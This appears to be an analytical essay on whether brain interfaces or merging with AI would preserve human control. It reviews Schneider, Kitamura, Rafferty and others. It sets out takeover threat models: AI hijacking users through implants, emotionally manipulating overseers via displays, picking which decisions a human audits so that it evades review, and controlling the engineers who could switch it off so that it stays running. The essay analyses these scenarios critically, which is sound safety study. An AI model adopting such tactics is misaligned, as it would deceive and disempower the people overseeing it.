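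Interfaces might also help with understanding. niplav suggests that they could let a person hold about eleven items in mind instead of seven, look up facts mid-conversation, or send a colleague a whole mental model without explaining it. But niplav doubts that this would be enough, because people would get a fixed improvement while the AI keeps improving. If an interface makes a person twice as good at supervising and the AI then becomes twice as capable, she can supervise it no better than before.

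Suppose an enhancement multiplies people's ability to supervise by *k*, and the AI's capability doubles every *T* months. The gap returns to its old size after *T* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* months. If *T* is 12, that takes 12 months for a doubling of human ability, about 40 months for a tenfold increase, and about 120 months for a thousandfold increase. The doubling time is invented, and no single number measures either kind of ability. The calculation only shows how quickly steady growth cancels a large but fixed gain.

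Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, that computers would still think far faster than people with interfaces. Musk conceded that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". The arithmetic supports that much, and a few extra years could matter a great deal if people used them to make AI safe. To keep pace indefinitely, however, people would have to keep improving too, with each enhanced generation designing the next enhancement. Pearce (2012) imagined something like this in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, with humans rewriting their own source code until they became superintelligent.

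A human partner could also become a burden. While the AI is the weaker half of the pair, the pair does better as the AI improves. Once the AI is ahead, niplav points out, the person holds it back, and a rival that uses AI alone may win. If employees who have merged with AI take an hour to approve a decision that a competitor's AI makes in a second, their company has a reason to stop asking them.

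Some philosophers accept that a biological brain can't compete with AI forever and propose replacing it. On their view, once superhuman AI exists, people might die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or integrate with them by becoming superintelligent themselves. Only integration would let people live as the machines' equals. It would probably require them to give up their biological brains eventually, either by replacing parts gradually or by uploading, which means scanning the brain and running a copy of it on a computer. This could happen after superhuman AI arrives, if its designers had made it value our enhancement. But then the AI's good values would have kept people safe, and enhancement would be one of the benefits.

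Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for the same direction in less detail, claiming that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines.

### Enhancement without an AI in the brain

Another group wants to enhance people without putting AI in their brains. They think researchers of present ability are unlikely to work out how to align a superintelligence, but much more intelligent people might. Such people could look for a mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction, or persuade governments to pause AI development while the alignment work continues. Under this plan, no one would build a superintelligence until the enhanced humans had solved alignment.

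Some advocates hope for minds three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable people alive. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread around their average. If ability follows a bell curve, the most capable of eight billion people is a little over six standard deviations above the average, so these minds would be at least nine above it. Nobody like that has ever lived, so we have no experience of how such a person would behave.

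One possible method is genetic, such as selecting embryos for traits linked to intelligence. Musk told Wait But Why that genetics was too slow, because a human takes twenty years to become an adult. Others would connect the brain to a computer that improved how the brain itself works and had no aims of its own. The best method depends partly on what alignment research lacks. Only a large change to the brain will be enough if it lacks raw intelligence, but if it lacks technical skill, a device that helped ordinary researchers learn faster might be enough and would probably be easier to build.

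Defenders of this plan find it attractive because people already have human values. An enhanced person would probably still love her children and want humanity to continue, without anyone having to specify those values. Defenders also expect brains to improve more slowly than software, which would leave time to notice mistakes. They consider a brilliant but flawed human much better than an unaligned superintelligence that might kill everyone, though they don't claim that enhancement would be safe in every respect.

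Critics reply that a brain can't become superintelligent without being altered. Engineers could change what is already there, which may affect the parts that made the person trustworthy, or add something new, which again means joining a person to an outside system. Even a perfectly successful enhancement could give someone insights so unfamiliar that she revised her values.

Critics also point to what people have already done with their intelligence, including dictatorship and factory farming. It might help to enhance only people of good character, but someone would have to choose them. Making enhancement available to everyone would avoid creating a small ruling class, but critics compare it to handing out nuclear weapons. niplav adds that intelligence may not bring wisdom. Many of the researchers building more capable AI are very intelligent, and if that work endangers everyone, their intelligence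 hasn't stopped them from doing it. Unless safety researchers got the enhancements first, the enhancements would also speed up the AI development they were trying to outpace.

The plan also recreates the problem of oversight among humans. Ordinary citizens could check a superintelligent person's reasoning no better than the reviewer could check the AI's. Someone persuasive enough to talk the world's governments into a pause could also talk them into other things, and persuasion on that scale is one of the abilities people fear in an AI. A human with that power would be more likely than an AI to share our basic concerns, but the rest of us would be relying on her goodwill.

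### Whether the person would survive

All this assumes that the person who undergoes a merger survives it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* disputes this for humanity as a whole, arguing that the outcome Altman considers good would also mean our complete disappearance. But Sauchelli, writing in a philosophy journal, suggests that a future in which only superintelligent AIs survived might not always count as our extinction, because that depends on who "we" turn out to be.

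For individuals, the philosopher Susan Schneider sets out the objection in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. She argues against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing. On this view, you are the way your senses, memory, attention and reasoning are organised, whatever material carries the pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, because the pattern remains while the water constantly changes. If he is right, a person could move from neurons to silicon and still exist.

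Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain and put his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When the scan ends, he is still lying there with the tumour. Elsewhere, an android wakes up with all his memories and believes it is Jake.

Both have Jake's pattern, so according to patternism both are Jake. But they are two people with different futures, and only one of them can be Jake, so having his pattern can't be enough. Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walked into the scanner and later walked out meets this condition, but the android doesn't. Under this condition, uploading creates a replacement instead of saving the person's life, and the person dies if the procedure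 destroys the original brain.

Nautilus also gives Schneider's two other reasons for caution. If a person is essentially her brain and body, she can't survive any move to silicon. And if silicon can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that behaved like her but had no experiences.

Jake's problem arises because the company made a copy, whereas Musk's proposal adds a layer to a brain that goes on living. Schneider's more general warning is the one that applies to it: after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you".

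Defenders of merging can reply that the change would be gradual. Imagine that surgeons replace 1% of a woman's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. It is hard to believe that she dies in the first month, when 99% of her brain is untouched. Later months are no different. If each step leaves her the same person, then she is still the same person after 100 months, when none of her biological brain is left. There is never a second woman with a rival claim to be her, and her path through space and time is unbroken, so she meets the condition that the android failed.

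The argument has the same form as a well-known puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and she loses a little of herself each month. The defender can answer that our bodies already replace much of their matter over the years, and we don't regard that as a slow death.

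The reply has a more serious gap as a defence of enhancement. It depends on every new part doing exactly what the old part did, so a woman who had all 100 operations would think only as well as before and would be no better at supervising AI. Parts that made her cleverer would change how she thought, and the example doesn't guarantee that she would then be the same person. Her defender would have to appeal to ordinary life, where most people accept that a child of six and the adult of forty she becomes are the same person, despite their different abilities and opinions. That comparison is reasonable but looser than the original argument.

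### Staying the same person and staying in control

Even a complete success here would settle only the question of identity. Suppose a woman's AI layer gets a 1% say in her decisions in the first month, 2% in the second and so on, and whenever the two disagree, the one with the larger say prevails. From month 51, the AI wins every disagreement. Under a theory of identity, nothing special would happen that month, because she has the same memories and friends as in month 50 and an unbroken path through space and time. She may be the same person throughout, but she has lost control of her decisions.

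Conversely, enhancement might change someone so much that, on Schneider's view, she no longer existed, and the person who replaced her might fully control the AI. Humanity would then have kept control, but the woman who agreed to the procedure would not share in it.

Gradual change may help preserve a person's identity but make it harder for her to keep control. A sudden takeover of her decisions would alarm her, but losing control of 1% of them a month would give her no obvious moment to object. Altman similarly observed about the merge in general that "gradual processes are hard to notice".

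Under our earlier test, a person controls a decision if a different judgement of her own, formed without the AI's influence, would have changed it. In a complete merger, she has no such judgement left to compare. An advocate can say that this is no loss because the combined judgement is now hers, but that is true only if what she wants governs the AI's part in it. Her feeling that it does, or her survival as the same person, cannot establish that.

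## The case that a brain interface would hand control to the AI

Opponents of merging with AI expect the AI's goals, rather than the person's, to govern the combined mind. If the AI thinks much faster and better than she does, it will do most of the thinking. The link that lets them work together will also show the AI what she wants and fears, and a two-way link may let the AI change her wants and fears. An AI whose goals differed from hers would have a reason to use that access, because she might otherwise object to what it did.

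### When one partner does most of the thinking

The worry that a brain and a computer would be unequal partners predates Neuralink. In 2005, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*). Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, thought it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

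Someone who does a small share of the thinking can still have a large share of the control. A client may do 1% of the thinking in a lawsuit and still decide whether to settle. But she has to understand the offer, and if only her lawyer can explain it to her, her decision depends heavily on his explanation.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the outcome would depend on how engineers extended the brain. An artificial extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might integrate with it gradually and leave the person's values unchanged. Software that worked very differently could substantially change how the original brain functioned, and even smaller differences might produce "cyborg values" unlike ordinary human ones.

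*On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic. It predicts that the human will become "nothing but a bottleneck" and eventually lose any part in joint control, either explicitly or implicitly. For example, a company would remove a human explicitly if it deleted the step that requires her approval, and implicitly if it kept the step but she could no longer understand what she was approving.

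Removing her still wouldn't give the AI control of her thoughts. For that, it would also have to change her mind.

### Takeover through the nervous system

niplav describes how an interface might let it do so, under the heading "Direct Neural Takeover Made Easy". A new AI would probably exist only on computers, without robots or factories, and would need people to act for it in the world. If it could write directly to someone's nervous system, it might hijack her and use her to start more copies of itself, perhaps on more powerful computers.

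Engineers could limit the link to a few bits of information and a few brain regions, but niplav doubts that this would be safe. A signal in one region can affect others. People also have some defences against manipulation through speech because their ancestors faced it, but those ancestors never had to resist signals sent straight to their neurons.

These points suggest the brain is vulnerable, but they don't show that an AI could steer it. A signal's effects are harder to control if it spreads through the brain in complicated ways. An AI might fairly easily confuse someone or cause a seizure, but to use her as an agent, it would have to produce particular intentions while leaving her able to walk, talk and pass as normal. Present devices can't produce such specific effects.

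A link that only reads the brain would prevent this kind of takeover, niplav concedes, although the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. The AI might still influence the user if she inspected its inner workings with software that displays them on a screen. An AI that understood both her and the software could change its own workings so that the display affected her emotionally, for example by suggesting that it was suffering from its confinement.

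As niplav notes, an AI could try to influence someone through her screen even if she had no implant. But a read-only implant would show the AI how her brain reacted to each display, so it could adjust the next one and measure again in a closed loop.

An AI that wanted to stop a person from interfering could cut her out of the system or change what she wanted. If she still held the passwords, signed the contracts or could raise the alarm, cutting her out might be risky, and changing what she wanted would let the AI keep using her authority. Once the AI no longer needed her authority or her silence, it would have little reason to change what she wanted.

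### What the user can't check

A device could also influence its user without any plan to control her. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, examine AI models that learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and could run a brain interface. They describe a "verification asymmetry" between the user and the device. Someone who types the wrong letter can see it on the screen, but someone using a brain interface can't see how the AI interpreted her brain activity, and the AI may act on that interpretation within milliseconds.

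They give the example of a paralysed person using a robotic arm. Her brain prepares for a movement before she is aware of intending it, and a device that detects this preparation can make the arm move more fluently. But if its designers reward it only for performance, it might learn to start the movement before she has committed to it. She may not notice, or may explain the movement to herself as her own choice.

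An AI that aimed to keep people using a device might also learn to influence their moods, like the app that made its users anxious. This is more plausible than a hijacking because it requires only a badly chosen objective and a crude way to affect mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the brain adapts to tools it uses regularly, so long use might make someone more reliant on the device or more open to its influence.

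A brain interface might also be hard to give up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian epilepsy patient whose implant predicted her seizures. When its maker collapsed and the implant had to come out, she described the removal as "taking away a part of me", and she later sued for loss of identity and autonomy. Nothing suggests that the implant manipulated her, but her case shows that a user may lose much more by giving up an implant than by deleting an app.

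Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that such systems owe their users the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes a client. A separate "guardian" model would enforce these duties. It would let the arm use early brain signals to respond better once the person consciously intended to move, but would not let those signals start the movement. It would also compare the device's predictions with what she later chose to do, and recalibrate the device if they differed.

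This should catch a device that misreads its user, but it might miss one that influences her, because if the AI has shaped her intention, its prediction will match her choice. The guardian would need evidence of what she would have wanted without the AI's influence, which is as hard to find here as it was for the reviewer with the city budget.

### Kitamura's model of consent

Kenta Kitamura, who favours enhancement, makes a more formal argument. Kitamura's *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* compares three ways to add processing capacity to a brain so that people can compete with AI: a brain-computer interface, a brain organoid (a piece of brain tissue, grown from stem cells, that surgeons would join to the brain), and a hybrid of the two.

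Kitamura writes Φ<sub>H</sub> for the capacity of the natural brain and ΔΦ′ for the capacity the machine adds. A person with an interface has a total capacity of Φ<sub>H</sub> + ΔΦ′, which can grow without limit if the engineering is good enough.

Her capacity to consent doesn't grow in the same way. Kitamura assumes that the user's own brain must do any processing that directly determines whether her consent is valid. If the machine did all of it, she wouldn't be consenting. If her brain did it alone, Φ<sub>H</sub> would be the limit. If they shared the work, her brain would still have to handle the information passing between them, which Kitamura calls I<sub>flow</sub>. The amount of consent she can process is then:

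I<sub>BMI</sub> = g(Φ<sub>H</sub>, I<sub>flow</sub>), where I<sub>flow</sub> ≤ Φ<sub>H</sub>

The function g rises when either input rises. Because the flow can't exceed what the brain can handle, the most consent she can process is g(Φ<sub>H</sub>, Φ<sub>H</sub>). This limit doesn't depend on the machine's capacity, ΔΦ′, so a stronger machine doesn't change it.

Kitamura doesn't specify g, but we can suppose it is the average of its two inputs. If Φ<sub>H</sub> is 100, the person can process at most 100 units of consent. Those 100 units are 10% of the pair's total capacity if the machine adds 900, and 0.1% if it adds 99,900.

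An organoid counts as part of the user's brain in this model, so it raises the limit. The risk to her identity is zero without an organoid and grows with the organoid's size. A hybrid can reach the same total capacity with less added tissue, so Kitamura regards it as the best compromise.

| Approach | Processing capacity | Identity risk | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural brain | Limited | None | Limited |
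| Interface | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| Hybrid | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

Kitamura then supposes that AI improves exponentially, with an ability of Φ<sub>AI</sub>(t) = Φ<sub>AI</sub>(0)e<sup>kt</sup> at time t. People want to protect their identity and consent, so they add only as much capacity as they need to stay competitive.

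- **Stage 1** lasts until t<sub>1</sub>, when AI equals the natural brain. Nobody needs to add anything.
- **Stage 2** runs from t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>2</sub>. AI has overtaken the natural brain, but people can keep up with an interface, an organoid or a hybrid.
- **Stage 3** begins at t<sub>2</sub>, when AI passes the most that an interface can offer while its user's consent remains authentic. Only organoids and hybrids can keep up after that.

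If an interface could quadruple a consenting user's natural capacity and AI's ability doubled every year, Stage 2 would last two years.

The interface keeps working after t<sub>2</sub>. Its processing capacity has no limit in the model, and Kitamura caps its usefulness only because the people in the model insist on authentic consent. Someone who cared more about keeping up could connect a stronger machine and leave more of its decisions unexamined, and she would be under pressure to do so if her competitors did.

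### Testing the model

Most of the result comes from the assumption that consent must happen in the brain. If only the brain can consent and its capacity is fixed, consent has a fixed limit. Kitamura's equations can't show whether the assumption is true, and Musk would presumably reject it because he thinks the AI layer would be part of the person, in which case its processing could count towards her consent.

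Even if the assumption is right, the limit may matter less than it seems. A patient learns more about an operation from a clear leaflet than from a confusing one of the same length. Similarly, a machine that explained things well might help its user consent to more with the same flow of information, but g does not include this effect. Patients also agree to an operation as a whole, not to every stitch. A person who could set good general terms for an AI might likewise authorise many decisions with one act of consent.

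Kitamura's claim that organoids make consent unlimited doesn't follow from the model. The model requires only that g keeps rising as the brain grows, and a quantity can rise forever without passing a ceiling. For example, 1 − 1/x increases with x but never reaches 1.

The model also sets the identity risk from machines to zero, because Kitamura measures that risk by the size of the organoid alone. Yet Kitamura lists "loss of individuality" among the ethical problems of interfaces. Schneider's objection to merging with AI would not affect the model's result. If machines did threaten identity, the hybrid might be no safer than an organoid, since its advantage comes from replacing some of the tissue with a machine.

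Finally, Kitamura assumes that consent from the added tissue would count as the person's own. The tissue would start with none of the person's memories and might not come to share her values. Kitamura also holds that a larger organoid would make the person's consent more authentic but would be more likely to change who she is, so the consent might be somebody else's. In a hybrid, an AI might even help train the new tissue through the interface, and so help form the judgement that was supposed to check the AI.

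None of this amounts to a takeover. A person never consents to much of what her own body does, including each heartbeat, and nobody thinks her heart has taken her over. Kitamura's limit leads to a loss of control only if the AI uses the decisions she doesn't examine for purposes she would reject. For the AI to control her cognition, it would also have to change the judgement she uses on the decisions she does examine. The model leaves out that step, since it treats Φ<sub>H</sub> as a constant and nothing the machine does alters the brain.

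### Sixty choices out of 6,000

Suppose an AI makes 6,000 choices an hour for a woman with a brain interface. It decides which messages to answer, what to buy and which news to show her. She can examine one choice a minute, or 60 an hour. Suppose also that she would reject 60 of the 6,000 if she saw them.

If the AI picks the 60 choices she examines each hour, it can take them all from the 5,940 she would approve, and she will find nothing wrong however long she checks. If the 60 are drawn at random, she has about a 45% chance of finding at least one bad choice in an hour, and more than a 99% chance over an eight-hour day. She examines 1% of the choices either way, so a report that gave only the number of checks would make the two methods look equally good.

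The AI's selection could also be better than a random one. If it honestly showed her the 60 choices it was least sure about, she might find most of the bad ones in the first hour. But this method works only if the AI is aligned, and she can't tell whether it is by looking at 60 sensible choices.

Checking a random sample of the AI's choices works well only against frequent mistakes. If a user checked 1% of the choices and the AI made a single disastrous one, such as changing her implant's settings so that it could write to her brain as well as read from it, she would have a 1% chance of checking that choice. It would be safer to build the implant so that nobody could make that change without her approval. The sample also has to be drawn outside the AI's control and before the choices take effect. Even then, the AI could divide a harmful plan into a hundred steps that each looked harmless.

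She also has to recognise a bad choice when she sees one. The AI might make 6,000 choices an hour even for someone who used only a phone, but an interface could also give it access to how she judged them. It could detect which choices made her uneasy and avoid showing her similar ones. If it could write to her brain precisely enough, it could make a bad choice feel right, and she would approve it no matter who had drawn the sample.

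### A dictator with access to everyone's brain

Rafferty (2021, *Journal of Futures Studies*) describes how a human ruler could use brain interfaces to control a population. Dictators already watch what people do and say, but a careful opponent can hide what she thinks. A device that read her brain might reveal how she felt about the government before she told anyone. Software could scan a state database of brain recordings for hostile thoughts.

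Devices that write to the brain would let the government act on what it found there. It might cause pain whenever someone considered resisting, or stimulate loyalty and suppress anger so that the thought of resisting never formed. It could also put the devices in captured rebels, make them loyal and have them lead the police to their friends.

Rafferty argues that a government like this might never fall. Its officials would not plot against it, and it would not need to provoke the public with violent crackdowns. To keep people loyal, it would "need only turn up the dial". Nuclear weapons would deter foreign invaders. George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan thought a totalitarian state could escape the danger of rebellion by ruling the whole world, because its people would have no better country to compare with their own. Rafferty thinks brain interfaces would make such a state secure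 even if it bordered free countries.

Free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships, as they do now, but dictatorships would no longer become free. Rafferty expects that every country would then eventually become a dictatorship.

Rafferty's argument works even if dictatorships don't quite last forever. Suppose that each century a free country has a probability *p* of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a probability *r* of becoming free. The share of free countries eventually settles at *r* / (*p* + *r*). If both probabilities are 20%, half the world's countries are free. If interfaces reduce *r* to 1%, the share falls to about 5%, and if they reduce *r* to zero, no country stays free.

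But *p* might fall too. Free countries could use the same technology to protect themselves, for example by checking whether army officers sincerely meant their oaths to the constitution. If *p* and *r* were both 1%, half the countries would again be free in the long run. Rafferty also assumes that the devices would always detect dissent. People punished for certain thoughts might learn to think them in ways the software missed. The government could retrain the software, but it might not always stay ahead of them. Rafferty concedes that an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack might disable the devices.

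### An AI in the dictator's place

Much of this mechanism would work just as well for an AI. In Rafferty's account, software already does the scanning and punishing, so an AI that stopped taking the ruler's orders could use the whole system itself. A misaligned AI that people could still switch off would also share the dictator's main motive of preventing a revolt.

An AI might even be more secure than a dictator. A dictator grows old and needs an heir, who may have different aims. He may leave himself and his closest allies without implants, and one of them could later decide to free everyone. An AI ruler would not have to die, and there might be nobody left with both the power and the wish to undo what it had done.

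Other parts of the comparison with a dictator fit an AI less well. A dictator has police who can force people into hospitals, while an AI would have to already control such a force, persuade the public to accept implants, or take over devices that people had chosen for themselves. Its access to the brain would depend on how those devices worked. *The Borg are coming*, a short forum post, points out that whoever designs and installs an implant decides where and when it reads and writes. It argues that the same technology could support a merger that people freely joined and could leave, or produce "mind-slaves" incapable of forbidden thoughts. An implant that physically could not stimulate the brain would be of little use for producing mind-slaves, whoever took it over.

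A dictator also needs subjects to grow food, fight wars and run the power stations. A superintelligent AI with enough robots might not need them, and it could then ignore people or get rid of them instead of managing their opinions. *The Borg are coming* raises the possibility that human brains can do something that computers can't do efficiently, which would give a ruler a reason to use prisoners as parts of a computer network. Unless brains have such an advantage, an AI would have the most reason to control people's thoughts while it still depended on them.

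### A device in almost everyone

Rafferty's dictatorship would need cheap, precise, two-way devices in almost everyone. Precision probably requires surgery, and regulators might allow it only for patients. A device that an army built for its own use might cost too much to give to a whole population. Even at 10,000 operations a day, a government would need nearly 14 years to reach 50 million people, and those still waiting could see what was happening to the others.

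Software that works on one brain may also fail on another. Signals from the eyes follow a similar layout in different people, but each person forms complex ideas through her own experience, so her brain may represent them differently. A controller might have to train its system on each citizen separately, which would be slow and might require her cooperation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that present systems can't decode arbitrary thoughts without extensive training and the user's cooperation.

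A defender of the argument could answer that people might adopt the devices voluntarily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention headbands already on sale that monitor brain activity during sleep and play sounds in response. People buy these closed-loop devices for their own reasons. Playing sounds to a sleeper is very far from making her loyal to a government, but if better devices improved memory or concentration, people might be eager to get them, and police would not need to force anyone to use them.

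An AI might also gain control without reaching everyone. If its goal were to stay switched on, it would mainly need to control the people who could switch it off, such as the engineers who ran it, the officials who supervised them and the generals who might intervene. Implants in a few hundred people are much easier to imagine than implants in billions. But the AI wouldn't need the implants if it could persuade those people in conversation.

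## The case that control of thought needs no implant

Some people argue that an AI could control human thought without an implant, because language, screens and reliance on AI would give it enough access. For example, an engineer who could switch off an AI may already spend her day talking to it through a screen. The AI can learn about her from her replies and influence her through its answers. Some add that people could lose control of their beliefs even if no AI tried to take it.

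### Screens as "indirect neurotechnology"

Saracini (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice*, argues that the usual definition of neurotechnology, a device that records or stimulates the nervous system, is incomplete. She argues that information becomes an "indirect neurotechnology" when algorithms adapt it to each person and deliver it on a large scale. AI-driven platforms alter people's attention, moods and decisions, which in her view resembles some effects of stimulating the brain directly. She also objects that campaigns for legal "neurorights" concentrate on brain devices and brain data, and so leave out influences that most people already live with.

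Saracini's paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiments. The claim that information changes the brain is also too broad to support her argument alone, since it would make anything people read and remember a neurotechnology. Her argument depends on a difference between AI-driven media and older kinds such as literature and cinema. An adaptive system responds to the reader, which creates a feedback loop that a novel's fixed text can't.

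A sceptic can reply that books, schools and advertising have always shaped minds, and that some of them also use feedback. Schools are the sceptic's strongest example. Teachers measure how far each pupil is from a target, the curriculum, and correct the error with more lessons, for ten years or more. The pupils didn't choose the target and most of them can't leave. Yet when governments have used schools to produce loyal citizens, some pupils have still become dissidents.

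The school's loop is weak in several places. A teacher with thirty pupils can't tailor every lesson to each one. An exam measures what a pupil can write down, which may not be what he believes. He also goes home to parents and friends who may tell him something else. An AI assistant could be stronger at each of these points.

| Influence | Adapts to one person | Reaches millions | Measures its effect | Is most people's only source |
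|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular book | No | Yes | Barely, through sales | Rarely |
| State school system | A little | Yes | Yes, through exams | For some subjects |
| Online advertising | Partly | Yes | Yes, through clicks and sales | No, because advertisers compete |
| Private tutor | Yes | No | Yes, through conversation | No |
| AI assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, through replies and later behaviour | Only if a few models dominate |

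None of these features is new by itself. A private tutor adapts to her pupil better than any advertisement does, but she can teach only a few people. An assistant could adapt as she does and reach as many people as a school system. Gesnot notes that ChatGPT had more than 100 million active users within two months of its launch.

The last column is the least certain. Someone who distrusts her newspaper can buy another. But if she checks her assistant's answer with a second app that runs on the same model, she may get the same slant again and mistake it for confirmation. A model from a competing company may give her a conflicting answer.

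### The Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider, who doubts that a person would survive merging with AI, thinks people may be joining a larger system anyway through their phones. Schneider (2024) sets out the argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. In outline:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, an integrated and adaptive network that spans the internet and includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
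3. People become "dynamical nodes" in that system, which means that they both send it information and receive information back.
4. If all this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

She concludes that connected people do become part of one.

The idea is older than the web. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells hoped for a "World Brain" that would give everyone access to human knowledge. A later version, quoted in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, treats society as a superorganism made of people, with the internet as the nervous system that coordinates them and reduces friction and conflict. Schneider's version is more modest in that she doesn't claim the network would be conscious or have feelings.

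Her first premise is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. She uses "hyperintelligent" for both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which far exceed people in some abilities and have serious deficits in others. She counts today's chatbots as savants because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also invent facts. By her definition, then, the premise is already true, and her argument doesn't require a system that outperforms people in general.

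For the third premise, Schneider contrasts a dynamical node with a part that only sends information, such as a camera pointed at a beach. Brain chips would make people dynamical nodes. She thinks chips may never spread beyond patients, but that a phone is enough to make someone a node. On social media, the platform receives information about a user's behaviour, and its algorithm decides what to show that user next. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, so they favour emotional material. Schneider also says that people remember negative, emotional information especially well, and that such learning tends to strengthen beliefs they already hold.

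The fourth premise adds little. Schneider's definition of a global brain includes human users as possible nodes, so anyone who is a node is part of the global brain in that sense. The argument depends mostly on the second premise.

### Whether a global brain exists

Schneider says a global brain must be a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds, whose many parts interact and adjust, and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. It must draw on a large share of the internet's content, have many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and face recognition, and include nodes such as data centres, sensors and users. It must also either pursue its own goals ("autonomous") or be controlled by an organisation ("leashed in"). Her example is Alphabet, if its services keep merging and becoming more intelligent. She says its search engine handles about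 92% of searches.

She believes the first and third premises but says she can't tell whether the second is true yet, because governments, for example, may run secret networks that outsiders can't examine. In January 2025, she expected the second premise to become true within five to ten years if nothing unforeseen happened.

The word "or" in her last requirement makes the premise easier to satisfy. A large company with well-integrated products might come close to a leashed-in global brain today. That could give the company a great deal of influence over its users, but the goals would be the company's. An autonomous global brain is far more alarming, but there is much less reason to expect one, because services built by rivals would have to act together towards something that none of their makers chose.

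Schneider cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek and learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. The experiment supports her claim that interacting AI systems can develop strategies their designers didn't expect. But one laboratory built both teams and the game, and the teams stayed opponents, so the experiment gives little reason to think that competing companies' products would combine into a single agent.

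It would also be hard to find out whether they had. Schneider describes a "network identification problem" in which one app can feed several networks, the networks overlap, and some of their members may be hidden. Even specialists might be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. If she is right, failing to find a global brain is only weak evidence against one. Researchers would still need positive evidence that one exists, such as rival services repeatedly changing their behaviour together when no shared event or instruction explained it. Schneider suggests that measures of complexity could gauge how closely services are integrated, but she doesn't apply one.

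### A system that nobody designed

Even if the second premise is false, a serious problem could remain. Schneider's "AI Megasystem Control Problem" concerns many interacting systems, whereas discussions of AI control usually concern one system that becomes too clever for its makers. Different organisations build these systems for different and sometimes opposing purposes, and the systems interact in ways that produce behaviour nobody planned. Each company can test and correct its own product, but none has the authority to correct the whole. She compares examining one system at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock. In an interview for Big Think, she told Markowitz that losing control of a megasystem was "far more plausible" than a single AI going rogue.

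Suppose a woman reads a story about a burglary. Her news app ranks stories by how long she spends on them, so it shows her more about burglaries. An email assistant from another company detects her interest and highlights an offer of home insurance. A shopping assistant then recommends a security camera, and every alert from the camera sends her back to the news. After a year she believes her street is dangerous, although crime there has fallen. Each product did what its maker intended, so an auditor examining them one at a time might find nothing to correct.

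Her sister shows her the crime figures, and she relaxes for a week before the alerts and headlines bring the worry back. It returns even though nothing in the arrangement has a setting for her worry, as a thermostat has for temperature. Similarly, a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom because of the bowl's shape. Schneider used the mathematical version of this image when she told Markowitz that AI models nudge people into "basins of attraction", where they wrongly believe they have had an original idea.

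The woman's worry falls short of control of cognition because it has a resting point but no target. Control would feel much the same to her, though, and her worry could turn into it. If the camera company noticed that anxious customers bought more cameras and chose to keep them anxious, it would have a target and a working loop without having to invent either.

### Being part of a system and being controlled by it

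Even if Schneider's forecast comes true and most adults are nodes in a global brain by 2035, the global brain would not necessarily control them. A person only has to exchange information with the system to be a dynamical node. A driver does this when she reports a traffic jam to her navigation app and receives a new route. She can still ignore the route, and the app may not be steering her beliefs toward any target.

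Two-way feedback also doesn't settle who is in charge. A thermostat and the temperature of a room affect each other, but only the thermostat has a setting. Voters and shoppers influence the systems they belong to, and those systems heavily influence them. We would have to ask whether a person's own judgement still affects what she decides, and she could be a node in such a system either way.

Schneider argues that when parts combine into a new whole, they lose options they had separately, which she calls "dissolvence". Cells in an animal can't do everything that free-living cells can, and people in a community give up freedoms they would have in anarchy. But a community can stop its members from robbing one another without choosing their opinions. The loss matters here only if it includes the freedom to judge for oneself, which dissolvence alone doesn't imply.

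She doesn't treat connection as harmful in itself. A global brain might resemble Wells's encyclopaedia, or protect people from natural disasters. She fears manipulation because people trust chatbots as companions despite their errors, companies collect users' personal data, and the techniques that hold people's attention on social media could work in chatbots too. People who can't tell which networks they are connected to can't judge how reliable those networks are.

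These facts would be worrying even without a global brain. A single chatbot that knew its user well and had her complete trust could exploit all of them except, perhaps, the last. The Global Brain Argument adds the scale of the danger and the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for it, but the means of control don't depend on a global brain.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental advances in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state until the loss was permanent. Their argument doesn't depend on a global brain or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

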